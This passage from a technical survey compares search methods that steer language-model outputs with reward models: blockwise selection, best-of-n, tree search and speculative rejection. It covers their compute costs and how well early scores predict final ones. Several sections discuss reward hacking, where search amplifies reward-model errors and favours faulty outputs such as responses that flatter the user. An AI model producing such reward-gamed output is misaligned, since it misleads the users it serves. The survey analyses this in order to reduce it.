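| Wang and colleagues, competition mathematics | 16 to 16,384 | accuracy | 4,096 |

The UltraFeedback result shows that allowing more drift does not always increase the reward. With responses of at most 128 tokens and 16 candidates per block, four-token blocks allow up to 59 nats of drift and 16-token blocks up to 15 nats, but the four-token blocks increased the reward less. Son and colleagues suggest that the value function predicts poorly how the outcomes of such short blocks will differ.

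Weak-to-strong search also worked best with shorter blocks for film reviews than for summaries, perhaps because a few tokens can determine a review's sentiment but reveal little about what a summary will cover.

Wang and colleagues trained a value model for models that reason at length before answering. It predicts whether an unfinished solution will lead to a correct answer. To create the training data, they cut solutions at random points and had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, complete them. Labeling the resulting 2.5 million examples required checking only the final answers, not the individual steps.

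The search keeps several unfinished solutions and samples two continuations of each. After every block, it uses the value model to choose which continuations to keep. At the end, it selects the answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighting each by its predicted chance of being correct.

Blocks of 4,096 tokens gave the highest accuracy at all three compute budgets tested, and accuracy fell as blocks got shorter. The solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, which is about three blocks of 4,096 tokens or 700 blocks of 16. One plausible explanation is that 16 tokens of reasoning barely change the chance of a correct answer, so most selections depend on errors in the value model. The test used a single competition with 30 problems, so each problem was worth more than three percentage points. The agreement across budgets makes the result more convincing, but 4,096 may not be the exact optimum.

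Selecting by block also improved on voting among whole solutions. With a budget of 256 solutions and the same value model, average accuracy over four competitions was 45.7% for the block search and 43.2% for the weighted vote alone. Selecting by block gave no similar benefit when the search returned the single solution with the highest value instead of taking a weighted vote. Choosing blocks at random and keeping the weighted vote did worse than choosing them with the value model, so branching alone does not explain the gain.

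Wang and colleagues estimate that with such long blocks, the scorer takes well under 1% of the computation. Users also have to wait much longer for the first usable text, though this matters less when the text is intermediate reasoning and they only want the answer.

### Fixed lengths and natural boundaries

A fixed block length is simple, but it can cut a sentence in a misleading place. If a block ends after "You can take both tablets together", the scorer may reject it as dangerous before the base model can add "only if your doctor agrees". The scorer may also accept the start of a harmful sentence because the harmful part comes in the next block. Longer blocks make such cuts less frequent.

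The problem is especially clear in mathematics, where Quamar and colleagues used a process reward model that scores completed steps. Their program looks for labels such as "Step 1", inserts a marker after each step, and averages the scores at the markers within a block. A block of 32 tokens was often too short to contain a complete step, so they used 64 tokens for mathematics and 32 for the other tasks. The method also works less well with base models that don't label their steps. Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their value model can score a solution after any token.

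For CARDS, which ends segments where the base model is uncertain, Li and colleagues found that rewards for partial text match final rewards more closely as the text gets longer. Quamar and colleagues argue that fixed blocks are sufficient with a process reward model and avoid the extra computation. But for harmlessness, they used a general reward model trained on human preferences, and its scores after 32 tokens were much less predictive of the final reward than its scores after 96.

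CARDS, which splits text at natural boundaries, produced modestly better output than STARS, which uses fixed segments. But changing the boundary rule also changes the average segment length, so such tests cannot separate the benefit of natural boundaries from the effect of length.

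## What the searches cost and which comparisons hold compute fixed

Block length determines how often a search compares candidates. The compute and time a search needs also depend on how many candidates it generates, how it scores them and how much of the work can run in parallel, so two searches that generate the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time.

### The cost of one 256-token answer

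The figures in this table are calculated, not measured. They assume every response runs to the full 256 tokens, and they leave out the prompt. The memory column also assumes the software keeps only one copy of any text that several candidates share. The last column counts the base-model passes that must run one after another.

| Search | Tokens generated | Texts scored | Most tokens in memory | Successive passes |
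|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 256 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Best-of-16 | 4,096 | 16 | 4,096 | 256 |
| Blockwise selection, $K = 16$, $M = 32$ | 4,096 | 128 | 736 | 256 |
| Best-of-128 | 32,768 | 128 | 32,768 | 256 |
| TreeBoN, 128 candidates, four layers | 32,768 | 512 | 14,336 | 256 |
| DeAL, $k = 10$, $l = 32$ | 84,480 | 2,560 | 585 | 8,192 |
| Speculative rejection from 1,000 responses, halved every 64 tokens | 120,000 | 1,875 | 64,000 | 256 |
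| Best-of-1000 | 256,000 | 1,000 | 256,000 | 256 |

Blockwise selection generates as much text as best-of-16 but scores as many texts as best-of-128.

DeAL generates more than twice as many tokens as best-of-128, and 81,920 of them are lookahead that it discards. An implementation could reuse the lookahead from the token DeAL keeps, since that lookahead already contains the most probable next token and most of that token's own lookahead, but this would save only about a tenth of the tokens. To save more compute, Huang and colleagues suggest generating the lookahead with a model that needs less of it.

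Speculative rejection generates less than half as many tokens as best-of-1000, but the saving depends on response length. If every response ended after 128 tokens, speculative rejection would generate 96,000 tokens and best-of-1000 would generate 128,000, a saving of only 25%.

Blockwise selection can also use less compute by scoring candidates before they are complete. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proposes a search that samples one short step per candidate, prunes, and extends only the survivors to the next selection. For example, a search could sample 16 openings of eight tokens, keep the best one and extend it by 24 tokens. A 256-token answer would then require sampling 1,216 tokens, instead of the 4,096 needed to complete all 16 candidates each time, though the scorer would have only eight new tokens to judge at each selection.

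### Why equal token counts take different times

A GPU can extend many responses at once. Sun and colleagues say that the waiting time for best-of-$n$ therefore hardly depends on $n$, as long as there are enough GPUs to hold all the responses.

The number of successive passes matters more for the waiting time. Assuming each pass takes 25 milliseconds, best-of-128 generates its responses in 6.4 seconds and DeAL takes nearly three and a half minutes. DeAL can extend its ten candidates in parallel, but it has to finish 32 tokens of lookahead before it can choose the next token. In Monte Carlo tree search, each simulation depends on the results of those before it, so a 256-token answer takes 12,800 successive simulations at 50 per token, the number used in the PPO-MCTS sentiment experiment. CARDS generates one candidate at a time, so every rejected segment adds to the wait.

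Blockwise selection needs no more successive passes than best-of-n, but it has to pause to score the candidates after every block. When Son and colleagues timed the two methods, both generated 16 tokens for every token they kept, but blockwise selection every 16 tokens took about three times as long as best-of-16.

*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the ranking of methods can change when the budget is time instead of tokens. In tests of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning was more accurate than a majority vote among several shorter ones for the same number of tokens. But the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast because the shorter chains ran in parallel. The experiment used no reward model or pruning, but the same trade-off applies to searches with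 many successive steps. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) also criticises existing methods for optimising compute rather than the performance of the whole system.

Caching affects memory and time. Best-of-n and speculative rejection can share only the prompt's key-value cache, while blockwise selection and TreeBoN can also share the cache for text they have already accepted. Sharing matters most when the prompt is long. With a 1,000-token prompt, best-of-128 holds 33,768 tokens in memory if the responses share the prompt's cache and 160,768 if they don't. *TreeBoN* mentions shared caches as a possible further gain, so its equal-token results don't include any savings from them.

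The scorer can also benefit from a cache. In the TreeBoN row, the candidates are 64, 128, 192 and 256 tokens long at the four selections. A scorer that rereads each candidate from the beginning processes 81,920 tokens in total, 2.5 times as many as the base model generates. The scorer can process a whole text in one pass, so reading is faster than generating, but it still takes computation.

The computation that scoring adds depends on the size of the reward model. Without a cache, DeAL's reward model would read about 411,000 tokens for one answer. The reward models in the DeAL experiments had 125 million parameters and the main base model had seven billion, so scoring would add roughly 9% to the base model's computation. With a seven-billion-parameter reward model, scoring would take nearly five times as much computation as the base model.

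### What each experiment held fixed

Researchers have compared these methods at equal drift, equal numbers of tokens and equal reward. The table lists the main experiments on preference rewards.

| Held fixed | Experiment | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on KL divergence | Mudgal and colleagues, dialogue | best-of-n over blockwise selection |
| Candidates per step | Zhou and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0 | chunk-level beam search over best-of-n |
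| Candidates per step | Son and colleagues, dialogue | 16-token blocks over whole responses, according to the reward models |
| Total tokens | Quamar and colleagues, four tasks | AdaSearch over best-of-30 |
| Tokens and estimated computation | *TreeBoN*, four datasets | TreeBoN over best-of-128 in most tests |
| Reward, with GPU time as the cost | Sun and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | speculative rejection over best-of-n |
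| Nothing, but with times reported | Li and colleagues, CARDS | CARDS over best-of-20 |

Holding the number of candidates fixed also roughly fixes the number of generated tokens, but not the cost of scoring. *TreeBoN* is the only one of these that estimates the total in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Its formula is

$$\text{FLOPs per token} \approx 2\,(P + 2 L d C)$$

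where $P$ is the number of parameters, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the size of the model's internal vectors and $C$ the context length. For Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, this gives about $2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token. The formula uses the model's maximum context of 8,192 tokens, so it overstates the cost of short responses by about a quarter. This does not affect the comparison, because the error is the same for both methods.

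Two other assumptions do affect it. *TreeBoN* doubles the compute estimate for both methods to account for one scorer as large as the base model, and assumes that the scorer keeps a cache. Without that cache, TreeBoN would need about 75% more computation than best-of-n. The published algorithm uses a DPO model to guide the tree and a separate reward model for the final choice. The formula may therefore leave out a third model, which could add computation equal to as much as half of best-of-n's total. TreeBoN's results are therefore at equal numbers of generated tokens, but perhaps not at equal compute.

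The best block length can depend on what the comparison holds fixed. In the RMOD experiment by Son and colleagues, short blocks did better than whole responses at equal numbers of tokens, but whole responses could do better under a given limit on drift.

The methods are harder to compare at equal time. With 16 candidates, blockwise selection took about three times as long as best-of-n, which could perhaps have generated 48 responses in that time. Going from 8 to 16 whole responses raised the worst-case reward only from 0.74 to 0.80, so best-of-48 would probably still have fallen well short of blockwise selection's 1.27. According to GPT-4o, however, the two methods were about equally good when they gave both goals equal weight. A user who trusts GPT-4o more than the reward models would choose best-of-16 because it finishes sooner.

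A saving can also look larger or smaller depending on how researchers report it. Suppose rewards are normally distributed and speculative rejection always keeps the best of its 1,000 responses. It then matches best-of-1000 with 47% of the tokens. With the same 120,000 tokens, best-of-n could generate 468 complete responses, and the best of them would score on average 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Researchers could therefore report the same advantage as using less than half the tokens or as gaining 0.2 standard deviations of reward.

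Sun and colleagues doubled $n$ until best-of-n matched the reward of speculative rejection. Under the same assumption, going from best-of-120 to best-of-3840 takes 32 times the compute and raises the expected reward by about one standard deviation. A method can therefore save many GPUs without improving the response much.

### Beam search and lookahead at equal budgets

Most comparisons at a fixed budget use mathematics problems, where researchers can check the answers. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-n, beam search and lookahead on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base model. Their process reward model is a value function, because they trained it to estimate, after each step, how likely the base model was to reach the correct answer.

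The beam search worked like TreeBoN, but selected candidates after each reasoning step instead of after a fixed number of tokens. The lookahead version extended each candidate by $k$ more steps, always taking the most probable token, before scoring it. All three methods added up the scores of the solutions that reached each final answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

Snell and colleagues measured the budget in complete solutions. Best-of-$N$ and beam search with $N$ candidates both use $N$, while a search that looks $k$ steps ahead uses $N(k+1)$, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates when looking three steps ahead. This measure counts generated text but not scoring or waiting time, both of which favour best-of-$N$.

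Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind at the largest budgets. Lookahead generally did worst at the same budget.

Snell and colleagues give two explanations for lookahead's poor results: it uses extra compute, and a stronger search exploits more of the reward model's errors. They found some solutions padded with repetitive steps and others only one or two steps long. Comparing lookahead and beam search with the same number of candidates, regardless of compute, would help separate the explanations, because the extra compute could not be the reason if lookahead still did worse.

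The results also depended on the difficulty of the problem. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the base model solved them. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget increased, while best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search consistently did better than best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

Choosing the search method according to a problem's difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. But Snell and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 sampled solutions, 128 times the 16 used for the search, and did not count them in the budget. They acknowledge the omission and leave estimates that need less compute to future work. The result therefore shows how much compute this approach could save if the difficulty were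 already known.

They also compared spending compute on search with spending it on a base model about 14 times as large. Search with the smaller model was often better on easier problems, while the larger model was usually better on the hardest ones. The balance also depends on how many requests the model answers. Training uses compute once, while search uses it on every request, so additional training becomes relatively more efficient as requests increase.

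### Later tests on mathematics

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* reports how many tokens each method generated, but does not hold compute fixed. The table gives the token totals and average accuracy over 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Tokens generated (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 82 | 72.7 |
| One beam, 6 candidates per step | 56 | 71.6 |
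| One beam, 20 candidates per step | 187 | 71.2 |
| Four beams, 6 candidates for each | 202 | 71.8 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 894 | 71.2 |

Most of the tree searches used more compute than best-of-8, so matching the budgets would probably have made them look worse. The exception is the search with the least compute, which used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and was 1.1 points less accurate. Best-of-5 would have been closer to it in compute.

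The average for Monte Carlo tree search is misleading because of one set of science and mathematics questions, on which it answered only 31.7% correctly, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, tree search would average 73.0% and best-of-8 would average 72.6%. But tree search generated eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8, enough to run best-of-87, so even this small lead is weak evidence in its favour.

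A newer experiment suggests that some of these failures come from the selection rule. Joo and Klabjan (2026) describe a search that keeps high-scoring partial solutions that differ from one another in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. This reduces the risk that one error in the reward model affects all of them. The method needs no additional training. They report that it improved on ordinary search with the same kind of reward model by 17% to 35% on average, and beat all the baselines, including those that score only complete solutions, in 14 of 16 settings. The result for one version of beam search at a given budget therefore may not hold for tree search in general.

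There is also no agreed theory of how often to score at a given budget. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) says earlier analyses ignored this choice or treated it as fixed, and proposes a model in which it varies continuously.

### Mathematics and preference rewards

These results may not carry over to helpfulness or harmlessness, partly because of the final vote. Several solutions to a mathematics problem can reach the same answer, so a search can combine their scores and reduce the effect of a single error. Helpful responses to an open question rarely match, so the search usually has to pick the highest-scoring response. In the experiments with 4,096-token blocks, selecting by block improved accuracy only when the search ended with a vote.

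The poor results for lookahead may be even more specific to mathematics. The process reward model that Snell and colleagues used was already trained to predict how a solution would end, so generating a few more steps could add little. A reward model trained on complete responses isn't trained to predict how a partial one will end, and a check for required words gives no useful score until the words appear. The NeuroLogic A\*esque and DeAL results suggest that lookahead helps more in these cases, but those experiments did not give best-of-n the same compute budget.

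Mathematics also has an independent test of success, so researchers can see accuracy fall when a search exploits the reward model. When an experiment on preferences reports only the reward that guided the search, the same failure looks like an improvement. An outside judge helps, but it can share some of the reward model's biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

The effect of difficulty might partly carry over. A capable base model can often write an acceptable reply to an ordinary request within a few attempts, much as it can solve an easy mathematics problem, so best-of-n may be enough. Search could help more when good responses are rare, for example when an attacker has made the base model begin its reply by agreeing to help. Testing this would require grouping prompts by how often the base model responds well and comparing the methods within each group at the same GPU time.

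## When partial scores mislead the search

A search that drops or selects unfinished text needs early scores that predict final ones. Three teams have tested whether reward models provide such scores. Sun and colleagues report positive correlations between early and final scores, and Quamar and colleagues report strong ones, but *TreeBoN* reports "barely any correlation".

### Three measurements

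Each team scored the beginning of a response and the whole response with the same reward model, then compared the two scores. Sun and colleagues and Quamar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation and Kendall's $\tau$. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Kendall's $\tau$ uses only the order of the scores. It is the share of response pairs that both scores rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for unrelated scores.

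| | Sun and colleagues | *TreeBoN* | Quamar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 from AlpacaFarm | 1 from AlpacaFarm | 50 from HH-RLHF |
| Reward model | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 7 billion | DeBERTa, 0.3 billion |
| Text scored early | length not reported | first third, at most 64 tokens | first 32, 64 and 96 tokens |
| Length limit | not reported | 192 tokens | 128 tokens |
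| Pearson | positive, shown in a plot | near zero, shown in a plot | 0.51 after 32 tokens, 0.97 after 96 |
| Kendall | positive, shown in a plot | not reported | 0.42 after 32 tokens, 0.84 after 96 |

A $\tau$ of 0.42 means the early score ranks about 71% of pairs correctly, since $(1 + 0.42)/2 = 0.71$. A $\tau$ of 0.84 corresponds to 92%.

Quamar and colleagues present their result as evidence for process reward models, but the DeBERTa model is the general reward model from their harmlessness experiments. Their test therefore doesn't show that training on intermediate steps makes early scores more reliable.

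### Why the results differ

Length alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Quamar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 after 32 tokens, while *TreeBoN* found almost none after up to 64. The size of the reward model does not explain it either, because the smallest of the three models gave the strongest reported correlation.

The choice of prompts probably matters more. In one detailed example, Sun and colleagues scored 1,000 responses to what appears to be a request for help hacking a bank account. A refusal and a compliant response usually differ from the first sentence, so an early score can easily separate them. If every response to a prompt is a reasonable explanation of the same thing, the final scores differ less and are harder to predict. *TreeBoN* tested only one prompt, which may have been a hard case.

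Pooling responses to different prompts could also have raised the correlation that Quamar and colleagues found. They do not say whether they calculated it separately for each prompt or across all 50 together. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response, and an early score can reflect this without indicating which response is better. Suppose average scores vary between prompts as much as scores vary between responses to one prompt. If the early score predicted the prompt's average perfectly but nothing about the individual response, the pooled correlation would still be about 0.71, higher than the 0.51 they found after 32 tokens. That correlation would not help a search, which only compares responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating a separate correlation for each prompt.

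Responses that finish early can also raise the correlation. If a response ends before the early score is taken, its early and final scores are identical. This could happen in a test that scores responses at a fixed length, but not in the *TreeBoN* test, which always scored the first third. When a response reaches the length limit, its "final" reward is only the score of a longer fragment. The correlation of 0.97 may therefore partly reflect that a reward model gives similar scores to the first 96 and the first 128 tokens of the same text, not that it can predict how a complete answer will score.

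*TreeBoN* concludes from a single prompt that the assumption behind speculative rejection does not hold. That is too little evidence, especially against 100 prompts with positive correlations. But positive correlations can be small, and *TreeBoN*'s tree barely beat best-of-n when an ordinary reward model guided it, which suggests that early scores were not much use there. The correlation is probably positive for most prompts and varies in strength with the prompt and reward model. Testing several reward models on the same responses, one prompt at a time, would give a clearer answer.

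### Scores that jump between sentences

Ending a block at a natural boundary helped only slightly. *TreeBoN* also scored openings that ended where the base model became uncertain, as in CARDS. These scores correlated slightly better with the final reward, but the correlation was still very weak.

With a different reward model, *TreeBoN* tracked a response's score as it grew. In an answer about estimating variance, the score changed by an average of 2.3 points per sentence. It fell by 6.1 points at "To estimate the variance of a variable, you can use the following formula:", then rose by 4.1 when the answer began to explain the symbols. When the answer reached its length limit, its score was about four points higher than before the drop. A search that compared candidates just after that colon could have discarded a good answer.

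Incomplete sentences do not explain all of these jumps. In an answer about Python, the word "Example:" raised the score by 3.1 points. A correct line of code creating a list then lowered it by 2.6, while a heading that wrongly called sets immutable lowered it by only 0.7.

Such jumps can distort a search's ranking of candidates because candidates usually reach them at different times. A search that scores every candidate after 64 tokens may score one during a dip and another during a peak. If every candidate introduced a formula at the same point, all the scores might fall together and leave the ranking unchanged.

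### The chance that the best response survives

Light pruning can work even when early scores correlate only weakly with final scores. The table shows the approximate chance that the best of 128 complete responses survives one round of pruning, assuming both scores are normally distributed.

| Correlation | Keep half | Keep a quarter | Keep a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 34% | 10% |
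| 0.3 | 79% | 54% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 76% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 93% | 64% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | 93% |

With a correlation of 0.5, speculative rejection could stop half of the responses and usually keep the best one, but a search that kept only one in 16 would usually lose it. TreeBoN normally keeps a quarter of its candidates, so Sun and colleagues and *TreeBoN* could both be right about how useful early scores are for their own searches.

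Repeated pruning increases the risk of discarding the best response. If that response survives each round with probability 0.9, independently of the other rounds, it survives three rounds with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ and six rounds with probability of about 0.53. To have a 90% chance of surviving six rounds, it would need about a 98% chance in each.

The rounds are not independent, because the same reward model scores much of the same text each time. If it gives the opening a high score in the first round, it will probably do so again in the second. However the rounds are related, a response with a 90% chance of surviving each of three rounds has between a 70% and a 90% chance of surviving them all. The chance is 70% if a different error could eliminate it in each round and no two of these errors ever occur together, and 90% if one error would eliminate it in all three.

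Partial scores also become more reliable as responses grow, so the first round of pruning is usually the most likely to discard a good response. This is a reason to prune lightly at first and more heavily later. Speculative rejection instead removes the same fraction of the remaining responses in each round, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the first round stops more responses than all later rounds combined.

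Losing the best response may reduce the final reward only slightly. With 128 normally distributed rewards, the second-best is on average only about a third of a standard deviation below the best. The loss is larger if the reward model gives low partial scores to responses with some feature that all the best ones share, such as a cautious opening, because the search may then discard them all in the same round.

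### How selection magnifies errors

An error that hardly affects a random response can strongly affect the response that a search selects. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A random candidate's error is zero on average. But the highest-scoring of 16 candidates scores 2.5 points above average, and only half of that is quality. The rest is error, because selecting the highest score favors candidates whose scores are too high.

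In this example, comparing more candidates still improves quality, but by less than one would expect from the scores. If the reward model makes rare, large errors, comparing more candidates can reduce quality. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a fault, such as praising the user in every sentence, and the reward model ranks such responses above all others when they should come last. It still ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-16 returns a faulty response 1.6% of the time, but best-of-1000 does so 63% of the time.

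### When best-of-n is optimal

Sriraman and Block analyse this problem for complete responses as part of their proof that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate. They argue that win rate is often more meaningful than expected reward because people usually compare responses instead of scoring them. They also use comparisons to measure the reward model's error, $\varepsilon$, which is the share of response pairs from the base model that the learned and true rewards rank differently. A pair counts half if only one of the two rewards gives a tie. Doubling all the reward model's scores changes the squared error used in earlier theory, but it does not change $\varepsilon$ or the response that best-of-n selects.

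Let $\mu$ be any model whose win rate the search should match. Up to a constant factor, best-of-$N$ falls short of it by at most

$$N \varepsilon \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The second term measures how much of $\mu$'s output is too rare in the base model for the search to find:

$$\mathcal{E}_{M}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\max\left(0,\; \frac{\mu(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - M\right)\right]$$

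Suppose $\mu$ gives an excellent response half of the time and the base model gives one once in 500 attempts. The ratio of these probabilities is 250, so the second term is $0.002 \times (250 - 100) = 0.3$ for $M = 100$ and zero for $M = 250$. More samples therefore reduce the second term but increase the first, which represents reward hacking (over-optimisation), so the best $N$ balances the two.

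Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, no method that samples complete responses from the base model and scores them with the reward model can beat a well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor. The proof raises the true reward on a small set of responses that the method rarely returns. The reward model's scores don't reflect this increase, so the method does worse than a $\mu$ that favours those responses.

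This theorem shows how the risk grows with $N$, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a typical reward model. The reward model in the controlled decoding experiments disagreed with human preferences on 29% of pairs. Some of that disagreement was probably noise in the human judgements, but if $\varepsilon$ were 0.29, the first term would exceed 1 with only three samples, even before the constant factor. The bound would then be trivial, because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1.

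### Choosing at random from the top

To stop reward hacking from growing with $N$, Sriraman and Block propose sampling $N$ responses, keeping the $N/M$ with the highest rewards, and returning one of those at random. With $N = 1000$ and $M = 16$, the method picks from the top 63.

Best-of-$N$ can make a response up to $N$ times as likely as it was under the base model, while the new rule can make it only about $M$ times as likely, however large $N$ is. In the example with one faulty response in 1,000, choosing from the top sixteenth returns a faulty response about 1.6% of the time with either 1,000 or 10,000 samples. The new rule's shortfall is at most $\mathcal{E}_M(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + M\varepsilon + 1/N$, again up to a constant.

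This variant eliminates the growth with $N$, but the term $M\varepsilon$ remains and a poorly chosen $M$ can still cause problems, so the abstract's claim that it "provably eliminates reward-hacking" is too strong. The rule also gives up some reward if the reward model is accurate. By the reward model's scores, choosing from the top sixteenth wins about 97% of comparisons with the base model, while best-of-1000 wins 99.9%. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method when users do not need performance to hold steady as $N$ grows.

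They also compare their variant with an earlier one that penalises drift by $\chi^2$-divergence instead. The earlier method prevents over-optimisation of expected reward, but they construct cases in which its shortfall in win rate exceeds that of their variant by an arbitrarily large factor.

### What carries over to blocks

The optimality result does not carry over to blockwise search because the lower bound applies to methods that sample complete responses independently. A blockwise search can sample new continuations of the text it has kept. In the length experiment with controlled decoding, this let 6 samples per block match 50 complete responses.

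Blockwise search, like best-of-$K$, can only make a response more likely by a limited factor, but the limit is much weaker. Choosing the best of $K$ blocks makes any block at most $K$ times as likely, so over $m$ blocks the search can make a response up to $K^m$ times as likely. With 16 candidates per block and eight blocks, that is more than four billion, compared with 16 for best-of-16. Few responses come near this limit, because the search would have to favour them strongly at every step. Still, a fault too rare to matter in best-of-16 could become common in blockwise search.

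Choosing at random from the top half of the candidates for each block would lower the limit to $2^8 = 256$, and comparing more candidates would not change it. But the limit would still double with each additional block.

A blockwise search also needs a reward model or value function that is accurate in more situations. In the theorem, $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's average error over ordinary responses from the base model. After several selections, the search may have reached an opening that the base model would almost never write, and a scorer with a small average error can still be badly wrong about such openings.

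### How backtracking limits accumulated error

Suppose a search tries to sample from the ideal trade between reward and drift. Let $W$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's completions of a text. This is the exponential form of the optimal value in weak-to-strong search. The search should choose each block with probability proportional to its base probability times the $W$ of the text it leads to. If $W$ is exact, the intermediate values cancel and the responses follow the ideal distribution. (Always taking the block with the highest value gives no such guarantee, as the counterexample in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows.)

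With an estimate of $W$, errors accumulate instead. If each estimate can be wrong by a factor of 1.1 in either direction, the probability of each choice can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.21. The worst case is a factor of about 4.6 over eight blocks and more than $10^{21}$ over 256 single-token choices. Errors in opposite directions usually partly cancel, but the search doesn't guarantee this.

Allowing the search to delete blocks can correct these errors. At each step, the program either appends a block or deletes the last one:

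- it appends block $b$ with a weight of $b$'s base probability times the estimated $W$ of the extended text;
- it deletes the last block with a weight of the estimated $W$ of the current text.

The probability of each move is its weight divided by the total. After reaching a complete response, the program goes back a block and continues. This is a random walk on the tree of possible responses. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum developed walks of this kind in the 1980s for approximate counting.

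Suppose two openings, A and B, are equally likely under the base model and have one completion each. The true $W$ is 1 for A and 3 for B, so the search should return A 25% of the time. But the scorer assigns 3 to A and 1 to B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated $W$ of the opening | 3 | 1 |
| True $W$ of the complete response | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of choosing it from the start | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of going on instead of back | 25% | 75% |
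| Share of responses without backtracking | 75% | 25% |
| Share of first complete responses with backtracking | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all complete responses in a long walk | 25% | 75% |

The walk often enters A but usually returns to the start because A's completion has a low weight. This removes half of the error by the time the walk reaches its first complete response. Over a long walk, the error disappears, because how often the walk visits a complete response depends only on that response's base probability and final reward. The estimates for unfinished text affect only how long the walk takes to approach the correct frequencies.

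The program can take a long time to complete its first response. With exact values, it is as likely to delete a block as to append one, except at the start, where it can only append. A first response of $m$ blocks then takes an average of $m^2$ moves, which is 64 moves for eight blocks and 65,536 for 256 single tokens. If the scorer gave a good opening a value close to zero, the program might almost never try it. The program also cannot list every possible block of 32 tokens, so in practice it would have to estimate the weights from samples.

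Monte Carlo tree search and RAIN's rewinding also return to earlier text, but they don't follow this rule and lack its guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the final reward is correct. If the reward model gives higher scores to complete responses that flatter the user, a long walk will return them as often as the ideal distribution for that reward would, despite the backtracking.
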